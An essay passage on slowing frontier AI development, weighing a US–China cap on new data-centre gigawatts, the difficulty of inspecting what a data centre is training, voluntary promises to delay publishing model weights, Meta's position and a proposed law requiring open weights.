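Training a leading model takes a lot of chips and electricity, which limits how many companies an agreement would have to cover. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a deal with China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each side can build. It argues that AI that improves itself would need enormous additional capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay.

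A limit in gigawatts on new construction would probably affect the American leaders more than the open developers trailing them. Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, which are a substantial part of its capacity for the Kimi models, according to The Straits Times. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need about 40 megawatts, or 4% of a gigawatt. Moonshot could train for a long time without needing any new construction that the limit would prevent.

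Inspectors also need to know what a data centre is doing. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. It compares this problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

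By that standard, an agreement about publishing weights has a big advantage over one about training speed, because a developer can hide a training run but not a public download. Publication is also a single decision, which the developer can postpone without stopping its research or closing its hosted service. Moonshot waited 12 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A promise to wait six months would lengthen that delay, and the developer would still earn some revenue in the meantime.

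Other companies detect a developer's breach of a promise to slow down only when it's too late to reverse. They could then refuse to host the model or sell the developer more chips, but the threat of losing that business would have to deter the developer in advance. A voluntary promise carries no such threat unless the other companies agree on one beforehand.

Meta signed the White House accord two weeks after Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, so it isn't opposed to written commitments in general. But the accord concerns each company's own controls and lets every company set its own pace, which is consistent with his view that labs should look after their own safety. A promise to delay publishing especially dangerous models might fit that view better than a shared limit on the pace of development, because Meta could make the promise alone and continue training.

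In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Gold (2026) proposes almost the opposite, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow AI down more effectively than Amodei's plan. It might, because a company would earn less from a model that anyone could host, and would have less to spend on the next one. But Gold would exempt models that companies use only internally, so a company could keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build a better one, which is the automated research that worried the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier".
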